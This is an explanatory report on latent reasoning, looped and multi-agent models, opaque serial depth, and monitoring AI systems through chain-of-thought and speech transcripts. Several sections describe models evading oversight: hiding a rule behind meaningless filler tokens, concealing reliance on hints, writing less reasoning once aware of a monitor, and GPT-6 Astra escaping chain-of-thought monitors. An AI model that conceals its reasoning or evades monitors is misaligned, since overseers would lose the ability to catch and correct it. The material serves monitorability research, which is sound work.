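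LOTUS combines loops with close supervision. It puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole model over all of them in parallel, six times. Each block corresponds to one written step, and training pushes each position towards the matching token of that step. With three billion parameters, LOTUS comes within 1.5 points of the accuracy of written reasoning and reduces reasoning time from 339 to 133 milliseconds. When the written solutions consisted of full sentences, the two were equally accurate and reasoning time fell from 964 to 141 milliseconds.

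However, these are short, easy problems. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compared methods on problems with written solutions of three lengths, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. With solutions of about 25 or 62 tokens, the continuous methods stayed competitive. On harder mathematics, where solutions averaged about 350 tokens, the best continuous method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning. The comparison did not include LOTUS, which may do better. But LOTUS's block layout has to provide for every step in advance, and leading models often write thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

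So far, continuous thoughts are much faster than written reasoning on easy problems but much worse on harder ones. The methods that come closest to the accuracy of written reasoning also tie the thoughts most closely to written steps. If this continues, accuracy and readability may improve together for a while. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a developer who finds a way to train thoughts using only the correctness of the answer would have no reason to keep them tied to written steps.

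### Whether the models use their latent steps

A model trained with six continuous thoughts can still reach its answer without relying on them. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, looked for such shortcuts. They call supervision weak if the thoughts are trained mainly according to the answer they lead to, as in Coconut and CODI, and strong if each thought has to match part of the written reasoning, as in SIM-CoT and CoLaR. In CoLaR, that part is the average of the vectors for several consecutive tokens.

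The simplest test was to remove the thoughts and make the trained model answer at once. On GSM8k, CODI on the one-billion-parameter LLaMA still got about 30% right, compared with 56% normally. Removing the thoughts made almost no difference to accuracy on ProsQA, a logic puzzle with invented words ("Every zumpus is a jompus") that asks which of two categories somebody belongs to. The exception was CoLaR, which fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

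They also kept the thoughts but added random noise more than a hundred times as large as the original vector, just before the answer. These are the accuracies for the LLaMA model:

| Method | Supervision | GSM8k | GSM8k with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
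| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | – | 61.7% | 0.03% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% score in the last row suggests that the noise kept the model from giving a proper answer at all. On a question with two options, a model that had merely lost its reasoning would still be right about half the time. The score is therefore doubtful evidence for Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the answer really depends on the reasoning when it is written but not when it is latent. The comparison among the latent methods is more informative and agrees with the first test. Models with weak supervision depend less on their thoughts, and on ProsQA most methods barely depend on them.

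This undercuts the best-known result for continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut solved 97.0% of ProsQA puzzles, against 77.5% for written reasoning, and attributed this to breadth-first search, exploring several branches at once instead of following one to its end. In one puzzle, they made the model continue in words after one thought, and it favoured one branch with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch, so it had evidently not committed to the first. But their own results already gave reason for doubt, because a version trained in the same stages with meaningless "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts scored 96.6%.

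Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same apparent search pattern in such a pause-token model, although the model never fed a hidden state back into its bottom layer. Changing the mix of training stages reversed the pattern in a model that did have continuous thoughts. The pattern therefore seems to come from the staged training, so it isn't good evidence that the thoughts carry out a search.

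Cui and colleagues tested the search idea directly on arithmetic, where the latent thoughts matter more. They had an improved version of Coconut take a few latent steps and then finish in words, and they randomly sampled 100 attempts per problem. After one latent step the model produced 19 different next steps on average, compared with 4 after one written step, so the latent thoughts do keep more options open. But the number of options should keep growing with depth in a breadth-first search, and it peaked at 20 after two latent steps and fell to 16 after five. The extra options also didn't help the model choose. At least one of the 100 attempts was correct for 82% of problems after one latent step, against 62% after one written step, but the most frequent answer was correct for 44% in both cases.

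A model may respond to changes in its latent thoughts even when it doesn't need them to answer correctly. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from Coconut on GPT-2, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic but stayed at 98% on logic puzzles. When they inserted all the thoughts from one arithmetic problem while the model worked on another, the output moved strongly towards the first problem's answer. Doing the same on the logic puzzles had almost no effect, but strengthening certain directions within the thoughts many times over could still change the answer. They conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree and depends on the task.

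Even a perfect translation of the thoughts could therefore be of little use to an overseer. On the logic puzzles, it would reveal little about why the model gave its answer, because the model apparently computes the answer directly from the question, using ordinary computation inside its layers. Before relying on such a translation, an overseer would have to check that changing the thoughts changes the model's behaviour.

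### Agents that exchange hidden states

AI agents still mostly exchange written messages. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes text as a lossy compression of each agent's internal state, and several research groups have tried to do without text. In Interlat, agents send each other their last hidden states directly, according to the summary in *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026).

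In one arrangement of LatentMAS, a system by Zou and colleagues, four agents work in sequence: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Only the solver writes text. Each of the others produces up to 80 continuous thoughts and then passes its key-value cache to the next agent. The cache, which attention reads from, holds a key and a value for every position at every layer. The key determines how relevant the position is to later ones, and the value is the content they take in. The next agent puts this cache in front of its own and can then attend to its predecessor's thoughts as if it had produced them itself.

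Suppose that agent A helps agent B with a problem. Whether this counts as latent reasoning depends on what A does before it sends anything:

| What A does | What A sends | Latent reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a document | Its cache | Only in the older sense, since B could have read the document itself |
| Writes out its reasoning | Its cache | No, if a monitor can read what A wrote |
| Produces continuous thoughts | A written message | Yes, but the message is a text bottleneck |
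| Produces continuous thoughts | Its cache | Yes, and no text appears until B writes some |

The definition works if it applies to the whole system, from the last text that goes in to the next text that comes out. If it applied to each agent separately, it would miss part of what happens in the last row, because B might write out every step of its own reasoning and still start from conclusions that A never put into words. The unseen computation can also be very long. With three agents, 80 thoughts each and a 40-layer model, it could pass through about 9,600 layers before the solver writes its first word. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up with the same kind of chain, each agent adds its instructions and thoughts to the memory it received, so the solver gets the accumulated memory of all the agents before it.

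LatentMAS needs no training. It uses a fixed matrix to convert each hidden state into something that resembles an ordinary input vector. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than that of the systems they compared it with, 71 to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that communicate in text, and answers about four times as fast. The solver probably still does much of the reasoning in words, where a monitor can read it. On a set of easy science questions, LatentMAS with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 581 tokens per question, compared with 724 for a single model working alone. These results would also be surprising if most of the reasoning happened in the latent thoughts, given how much training Coconut needed.

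*Agent Primitives* (2026) tests the handover only between agents that run the same model, because the receiving agent has to be able to use the sender's cache as its own. With this method, agents built on different companies' models would still have to communicate in text.

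## Measuring how much a model can work out without writing it down

A model's design limits how long a computation it can run between readable steps, and an overseer can calculate this limit before training. Researchers test how much of this capacity a trained model uses by stopping it from writing out its reasoning and recording which problems it still solves.

### Opaque serial depth

The argument that hard tasks push reasoning into text relies on counting layers, but a layer is not a well-defined unit. For example, it is unclear whether a small rescaling step counts as a layer, or whether attention should count for more than a simple multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

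A circuit breaks a computation down into gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so only chains of dependent gates add depth. Adding four numbers requires a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding 8,192 numbers requires a depth of 13, because 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192.

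The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then mark some points in the computation as interpretable. Normally these are the prompt and every token the model writes. For each interpretable point u, they consider the circuits C that compute u from other interpretable points:

opaque serial depth = max<sub>u</sub> min<sub>C</sub> (length of the longest path in C)

The measure is the length of the longest stretch of computation between readable points, after making each stretch as parallel as possible. The circuit representing the computation may grow only polynomially in size with the network's number of parameters. Without that limit, a table listing the right output for every possible input would qualify as a circuit, and a model that reasons at length could appear to do very little.

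Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate the depth of one circuit that is known to work, which gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the model with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the model with 27 billion. They also released a program that produces a bound in seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. However, the program's results for Gemma 3 were about 28% too high.

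Redwood Research (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposes a version that AI companies could calculate and publish. For a standard transformer, the AI safety organisation gives this approximation, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ number of layers × (4 log<sub>2</sub>(hidden size) + log<sub>2</sub>(context length) + 17)

The hidden size is the length of the vector at each position, and the context length is the number of tokens the model can take in. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer.

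### A worked example

The table compares four ways of running a model with 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, first in layers and then in Redwood's finer steps. By Redwood's formula, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| Design | Layers between readable tokens | Redwood's depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80 | 6,880 |
| Six continuous thoughts before the answer | 7 × 80 = 560 | 48,160 |
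| 60 of the 80 layers looped four times | 20 + 4 × 60 = 260 | 22,360 |
| Both | 7 × 260 = 1,820 | 156,520 |

Six thoughts require seven passes because the model needs one more pass to produce the first word of the answer. Looping multiplies only the layers inside the loop.

According to Redwood Research, no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. Open-weight models have deepened only slowly in recent years, because developers have mostly had them write longer chains of thought instead. Six continuous thoughts would take this fairly typical model well outside that range.

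The same counting works for several agents. When agents in a chain pass hidden states to one another, as in LatentMAS, their depths add up, whereas a written message starts the count again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if a model stores hidden states in a permanent memory and builds on them later, its architecture no longer limits how much it can work out without writing it down.

### Why a longer prompt adds almost no depth

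Attention only carries information up through the layers, so any chain of computation in the 80-layer model ends after 80 layers, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt gives the model more material to combine at each step but doesn't increase the number of steps it can take in a row.

The one small exception is attention, which adds up contributions from every earlier position, so a longer context needs a few more rounds of addition. In the example above, doubling the context adds one step per layer, or 80 steps on top of 6,880. For the largest Gemma 3 model, it adds 20 steps.

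Recurrent layers, by contrast, pass a running state from each token to the next within the same layer, so a chain of computation can grow with the length of the text. Some recent models replace part of their attention with related layers. Redwood cites Kimi-K3 as an example, which has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, and considers this somewhat concerning for monitoring.

### What counts as readable

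The result of this calculation depends on which points count as interpretable, and there is no agreed test for that. A text diffusion model, for example, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that one such model, DiffusionGemma, is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times as deep if people can.

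Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to check whether someone who sees only the point in question can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded at that point, such as imitating human text.

Redwood turns the training-based approach into a rule that a company can apply before training starts. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if the developer has neither added new tokens without such a meaning nor rebuilt the model to use existing ones as a code for something else. Later training doesn't change whether a token counts as readable, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it assigns the same depth to a model with garbled reasoning as to one with clear reasoning.

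Redwood's definition of understandable material includes audio, though its researchers are less sure about reasoning in media other than text. Including audio makes a large difference for a speech model such as Moshi. The layer count restarts every 80 milliseconds if Moshi's audio codes qualify as readable, but can reach 120,000 over five minutes of silence if only words do. For monitoring, counting only words seems more sensible, because many different code sequences sound like the same silence.

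### A limit on computation, not a measure of skill

Low depth is informative because some problems need many steps in a row, however much a computer does in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a standard form of planning as an example, although the proof that it needs many steps depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures. A model with low depth should struggle to do much planning of this kind without writing anything down.

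A high depth is much weaker evidence about how much a model can work out without writing it down. The calculation uses only the architecture, so a model with random weights has the same depth as a trained model with the same architecture. Trained models can also leave depth unused. Coconut's continuous thoughts multiply its depth, yet it did just as well on the ProsQA puzzles without them.

Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel or how well it uses each step, so two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they can solve without writing anything down. Redwood presents its measure as a complement to tests of ability rather than a replacement.

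### Filler tokens

One such test lets the model compute more before it answers, without giving it any useful text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer immediately, either directly after the question or after a fixed sequence of filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The sequence was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the answer. Apart from the tiny effect of a longer prompt, it also added no depth to the computation. But the model computes hidden states at every filler position and can use all of them when it answers.

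The problems were multiplications of two four-digit numbers and expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
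| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic with filler. However, its programming interface did not let the researchers insert the filler themselves, and they warn that this may have skewed which attempts counted toward the result. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve because it solved 99.8% of the nested problems without filler.

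The evidence is mixed on whether models work on the problem while they process the filler. In Qwen3-235B, a list of animal names helped the model more on a code-reading task than Fibonacci numbers did, and a simple classifier could also predict the answer better from the hidden states over the animal names. This suggests that the model was working on the problem as it processed them. But in one multiplication test, the benefit remained even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from seeing the question. The model can't have been working on the question at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention was distributed.

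Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow a hidden rule. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" if the result was odd. It followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and in 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication did not get worse. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, so a monitor reading it would have seen no trace of this work. Filler gave no significant gain with two harder rules.

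These effects are real but modest, and much smaller than the benefit of an ordinary chain of thought. Attempts to strengthen them by training Qwen3-235B mostly failed. For now, filler tokens matter more as proof that a model can do useful computation while writing meaningless text than as a practical way to evade a monitor.

### How long a problem a model can solve in its head

AISI measures the same ability without filler, by finding the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve with no written steps. It expresses a problem's difficulty as the time a person would need to solve it, though the model may answer in seconds.

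Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, collected AISI's results from testing leading models before release. They conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had previously tested solved problems that take such a student about six minutes.

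AISI's estimates in Astra's system card were somewhat lower, but Astra was at roughly seven to nine times the earlier level in both comparisons. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

The minutes also don't translate into a number of computing steps. A student may spend half an hour on wrong approaches, while a model that recognises the type of problem can go straight to the right one. Competition problems are also short, self-contained and similar to many published ones, so the figures don't imply that Astra could plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage without writing it down. They do show that the set of tasks hard enough to force a model to reason in text is shrinking quickly.

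AISI also tested whether models can control what they write when they reason in words. Recent models succeeded more often than older ones when told to leave out a particular piece of content, but they still struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

Awareness of being watched may give a model a motive to write down less of its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's own tests found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. A model's awareness of a monitor can therefore reduce the text available to that monitor, even without a change in architecture.

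### The GPT-6 Astra episode

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states that people cannot read.

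Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, immediately responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics objected more to the precedent than to this model. They thought no company should give up any readable reasoning for better performance, because competitors would then feel free to go further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered the next day that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW (2026) quoted him. He did not deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI only referred him back to the statement.

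Pachocki's figure is partly reassuring, because a model that reasoned mainly in continuous thoughts would be far deeper than GPT-4. Astra is apparently not such a model and still has to write out long reasoning. But it could still be looped, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 separate ones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth or explained how Pachocki measured depth, so outsiders can't check the comparison. A factor of two also isn't necessarily small, since Redwood estimates that doubling depth through loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

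The system card that OpenAI published with Astra gives more detail on the consequences than on the cause. Besides the drop in monitorability, it reports that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded" (quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI had tested the model under two conditions, described in *Astra is hard to monitor*, and monitorability fell both when the testers left the model's behaviour towards monitors alone and when they gave it a reason to evade them.

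The fall was steepest when testers told the models to evade the monitor. Forkast, a news site, reports that in this case a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's misbehaviour but less than 11% of Astra's. Control over written reasoning, which AISI also tested, rose from 16.1% to 60.9% for reasoning of the same length.

OpenAI also reports some reassuring findings. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mainly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The worst results came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) therefore suggests that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. But Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, described himself as "deeply worried" in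 a post quoted by the news site The Stack. Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, said that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

Whether loops caused the decline is still unknown. Redwood Research says only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important factor. The best direct test so far is *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), which used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance in which users can change the number of loops. In some of the tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on it.

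The score allows for the possibility that a model may not need the hint. Suppose the hint raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. At least half of the successes are due to the hint, so a perfect monitor should flag at least half of them. If a monitor flags only 30% of the successes, its score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

When the smaller model was told to conceal the hint, going from four loops to eight reduced its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score changed little on the other five tasks. The model's accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so a general loss of ability does not explain the drops. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no systematic difference, although those models also differed in training. Extra loops can therefore make concealment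 easier, at least in small models, but a looped design does not by itself make a model hard to monitor.

In November, OpenAI published its own study of architecture and training. Pachocki and colleagues used two stand-ins for monitorability, which they call imperfect. These were a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and its ability to control what its chain of thought contains. Models solved problems better without a chain of thought after some architectural changes and when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted ordinary text more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

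The result about perplexity may be more troubling than the press report that started the episode, because predicting text well is the basic aim of training a language model and every developer works on it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing, and called on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. The relationship would also help explain how Astra could improve so much if its depth really is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, since a better model gets more out of each layer. Proposals to report or cap depth would not prevent that.

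### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

Without the reasoning, a monitor still has the model's actions and answers, but these were much less useful in the tests by Guan and colleagues. How much is lost should depend on what the monitor is looking for. These tests, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, fall into three groups.

Some tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the model. The answer alone is poor evidence, since a model can reach the same answer with or without the hint. In other tests, the monitor must identify the steps that led the model to a correct answer, and the answer usually reveals nothing about them. In the remaining tests, the monitor looks for a property of the response, which it can examine directly. Not seeing the model's reasoning should therefore matter least in these tests, though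 the monitor may still miss a subtle flaw.

Outside the laboratory, the loss should also be small for openly destructive actions and large for sandbagging. AISI expects monitoring to remain useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

Guan and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning it writes in reply. This may recover information when the model wrote little because the task was easy for it. It is less promising when the model is trying to evade the monitor, because the model can also control its replies. The questions also come too late to prevent a harmful action unless the system delays the action until the model has answered.

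## Transcribing speech and monitoring the transcript

The simplest way to monitor a speech-to-speech model is forced transcription, which means turning speech into text and running an ordinary monitor on the transcript. This needs no access to the model's internals, and developers can reuse the monitors they already run on written chats. It restores input and output monitoring, but not monitoring of the chain of thought.

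### Two sources for a transcript

An independent transcript comes from a separate speech recogniser that listens to the audio. OpenAI's developer reference page *Realtime* lists six recognisers that can be attached to a voice session, one of which also labels the speakers. A self-produced transcript comes from the speaking model's own text stream, such as Moshi's. GPT-Live-1 supplies text for both sides of the call, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how closely the response text matches the audio.

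The two transcripts can differ because a text stream like Moshi's does not fully determine the sound. The speech can in principle omit, add or replace a word. Most such mismatches would presumably be harmless voice generator errors. But a model that had learned to write innocuous text while saying something else aloud would produce the same kind of mismatch, and a monitor that read only the text stream would miss it.

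Comparing a model's text stream with an independent transcript of its audio can reveal when the model says something other than what it wrote. Suppose the text stream contains "I can't recommend doubling the dose" and an independent recogniser transcribes the same audio as "I can recommend doubling the dose". Either the model said something different from its text, or the recogniser misheard. The comparison can't show which happened, so the operator needs a second recogniser or a person to listen to the clip. Recognisers make mistakes so often that an alarm for every difference would be useless. A workable version would ignore differences in spelling and filler words, raise an alarm only when the monitor classifies the two texts differently, and track whether a model's mismatches are more frequent on dangerous topics.

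An independent recogniser gives better evidence than the model's own transcript of what the listener heard. For the user's side of the call, however, the model's transcript can be useful because it shows how the model interpreted the speech. If a model books the wrong flight because it misrecognised "Austin" as "Boston", a correct independent transcript would not explain the booking, but the model's own transcript would show the mistake.

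Running a speech recogniser alongside a voice model is fairly cheap. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for the voice layer of GPT-Live-1. Its recogniser *GPT-Live-Transcribe*, which returns text while the person is still speaking, costs 1.7 cents a minute, adding about a third to that price.

### From sound to an alarm

A transcript monitor is a chain of programs, and a mistake early in the chain affects everything after it.

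The transcription system first finds the stretches of audio that contain speech. Whatever this step discards, such as a whispered aside, never reaches the monitor. Many systems also have to detect when a speaker has finished. Older ones waited for a silence, which fails when people pause to think. *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a December 2026 technical post from the French AI company Mistral, describes a real-time recogniser with a separate output for detecting this, which draws on the meaning of the speech.

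Next, the system works out who is speaking, which is called diarization. This is easier for a voice service, because it generates the model's voice itself and can keep that audio separate from the microphone's. But the microphone may also pick up a second person, a television or the model's own voice from a loudspeaker. A monitor that attributes a threat from a film to the user will raise a false alarm. Mistral argues that the usual diarization scores, which measure how accurately the system marks when each speaker starts and stops, have shortcomings. It prefers scores based on whether the right words are attributed to the right speaker. That seems the right choice for monitoring, because assigning a sentence to the wrong person does much more harm than placing a boundary a third of a second too late.

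Next, a recogniser turns the speech into text. Mistral's, a typical recent design, has an encoder that turns the sound into 12.5 vectors per second and a language model that reads these vectors and writes the text. Starting from a larger language model improved the recognition of medicines, places and well-known people, because the model had already learned the names. But using learned language patterns to resolve unclear sounds also biases a recogniser towards what people usually say, which can make it miss the unusual speech a monitor is meant to catch. Operators can partly counteract this by supplying a list of expected terms, which for a safety monitor might include drug names and slang.

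The transcript then goes to the monitor, usually the same classifier or language model that scores typed messages. If the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the conversation, redirects it or saves it for a person to review.

Each stage can lose some dangerous passages, and the losses compound. If speech detection keeps 98% of the dangerous passages, the recogniser gets the decisive words right in 95% of those, and the monitor flags 90% of the correctly transcribed passages, the whole chain catches 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%. An operator who knows only the monitor's results on written text would expect 90%.

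### Word error rate

Developers measure recognisers by word error rate. They align the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A voice model might say, "If the pain comes back tonight you should not take another two tablets before you have spoken to your doctor." If the recogniser drops only the word "not", it makes one error in 20 words, a word error rate of 5%, but the transcript now contains the opposite advice.

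A second recogniser might write "shouldn't" for "should not" and "you've" for "you have". Each contraction counts as one replaced word and one missing word, so this transcript has four errors and a word error rate of 20%, although its meaning is right. Developers reduce this problem with a normaliser, a program that puts both texts into a standard form before the comparison. Mistral has released the one it uses for more than 50 languages. Even after normalisation, a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the".

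In this example, the missing "not" causes a false alarm. The opposite mistake is worse, because a recogniser that adds a "not" to dangerous advice makes it look safe. At 150 words a minute, a ten-minute monologue has 1,500 words, so a 5% error rate means about 75 errors, but the rate doesn't show whether any of them affect words that matter. An overseer would learn more by running the monitor on both the correct transcripts and the recogniser's, and counting how often its verdict changes.

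### How accurate recognisers are

Mistral tested its speech recognisers on FLEURS, a public collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud, with about three hours of speech per language. It averaged word error rates over the 45 languages that all the recognisers in the comparison support. The larger of its two new models, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, had a lower average error rate than Scribe v2, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, and OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and GPT Transcribe, and it matched Microsoft's Transcribe 2. The smaller model came third. The leading models ranked in the same order whether or not the language was specified in advance.

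The ranking is less informative for monitoring than it looks, because an average over languages can hide high error rates in a few of them. If a recogniser had an error rate of 5% in 40 languages and 40% in another five, its average would be just under 9%. The comparison also leaves out eight of the 53 languages that Mistral's recogniser supports, because at least one competitor doesn't support them. These are probably among the harder ones. A monitor that works well in English may therefore miss much more in a language with few recordings to learn from. Users who want to avoid the monitor could switch to such a language if the voice model understands it.

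FLEURS also differs from a phone call in that its speakers read prepared sentences one at a time. The results therefore don't show how well a recogniser works in a moving car, on a bad line or when two people talk at once. Overlapping speech is common in ordinary conversation, and full-duplex models let people talk over a machine too. Mistral reports leading results for assigning words to speakers, which is closer to this problem, but an operator would still have to test a recogniser on recordings from its own service.

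The most important factor for oversight is how well the monitor's recogniser picks up speech compared with the voice model. OpenAI advertises GPT-Live-1 as better than earlier systems at handling background noise. If a voice model can make out a mumbled request in a crowded bar and the recogniser can't, the monitor can miss parts of the conversation. The gap could widen as voice models improve, unless operators upgrade their recognisers at the same pace.

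### What a perfect transcript leaves out

Even an error-free transcript would leave out most of what is in the sound. "Sure, go ahead" can be encouragement or a warning, depending on the tone. The transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether or not the user is crying.

A transcript also doesn't show what a speaker sounds like. OpenAI lists "child-coded voice" among the risks that testers examined before the release of GPT-Live. A request in a child's voice may call for a different answer from the same request in an adult's, but the transcripts would be identical. The model's own voice can also be a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the speech model GPT-4o on rare occasions imitated the user's voice in testing without being asked to. A transcript of such an incident would show an ordinary reply. OpenAI detected the wrong voices with a classifier that works on the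 audio itself. According to the system card, text also doesn't capture background noises and sound effects in the model's output.

Transcripts also lose timing, such as a long pause before a "yes" or the overlap when a model keeps talking over a user who is trying to object. Transcripts of full-duplex conversations may even remove it on purpose. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server behind ChatGPT's voice mode doesn't necessarily turn a brief "mm hmm" from the model into a separate message, and that it keeps the model's displayed responses coherent even when the user speaks in the middle. That makes the chat easier to read, but a monitor that receives these messages can't easily tell whether the model ignored an interruption.

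These omissions matter for safety as well as style. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) found that the safety behaviour of audio models changes with how a speaker delivers a request, even when the words stay the same. A monitor that reads the transcript can still catch an unsafe answer, but the transcribed request does not show why the model gave it.

The same words can also do more harm in speech than in writing. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o partly because it "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same content as text. If that is right, a monitoring threshold chosen for typed chats will be too lenient for some spoken ones.

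### Why the check can come after the listener has heard the words

When a conversation has clear turns, a system can check the user's words before the model answers. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes software that does this for OpenAI's older voice models. The software switches off the model's automatic replies, waits for a transcript of the user's turn and runs the check. If the text passes, the software triggers the model's reply, and if not, it speaks a warning. This makes the user wait slightly longer, but the model never replies to an unchecked request.

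The model's own speech is harder to hold back for checking. A turn-based model can generate speech faster than it plays, so a monitor can check some of the audio before the user hears it. A full-duplex model can't generate speech far ahead of playback, because whether it should speak at each moment depends on what the user is doing.

Suppose such a model speaks 2.5 words a second and begins a 20-word sentence, which will take 8 seconds. The sixth to tenth words, spoken between seconds 2 and 4, are dangerous advice. The recogniser needs 0.5 seconds to return a word, the monitor 0.3 seconds to score the text and the system 0.2 seconds to cut the audio, a total of one second. These delays are invented but plausible.

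| Arrangement | System cuts the audio at | What the listener has heard by then |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor waits for the end of the sentence | 9.0 s | The whole sentence and two or three words of the next |
| Monitor scores the text after every word | 5.0 s | All of the advice and two or three more words |
| Same, with playback 3 seconds behind the model | 5.0 s | Only the five words before the advice |

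Checking after every word stops the model four seconds sooner, but the listener still hears at least some of the advice. To prevent this, playback has to lag by the length of the advice plus the time the check takes. A three-second lag would ruin the conversation, because a "mhmm" that arrives that late is worse than no response.

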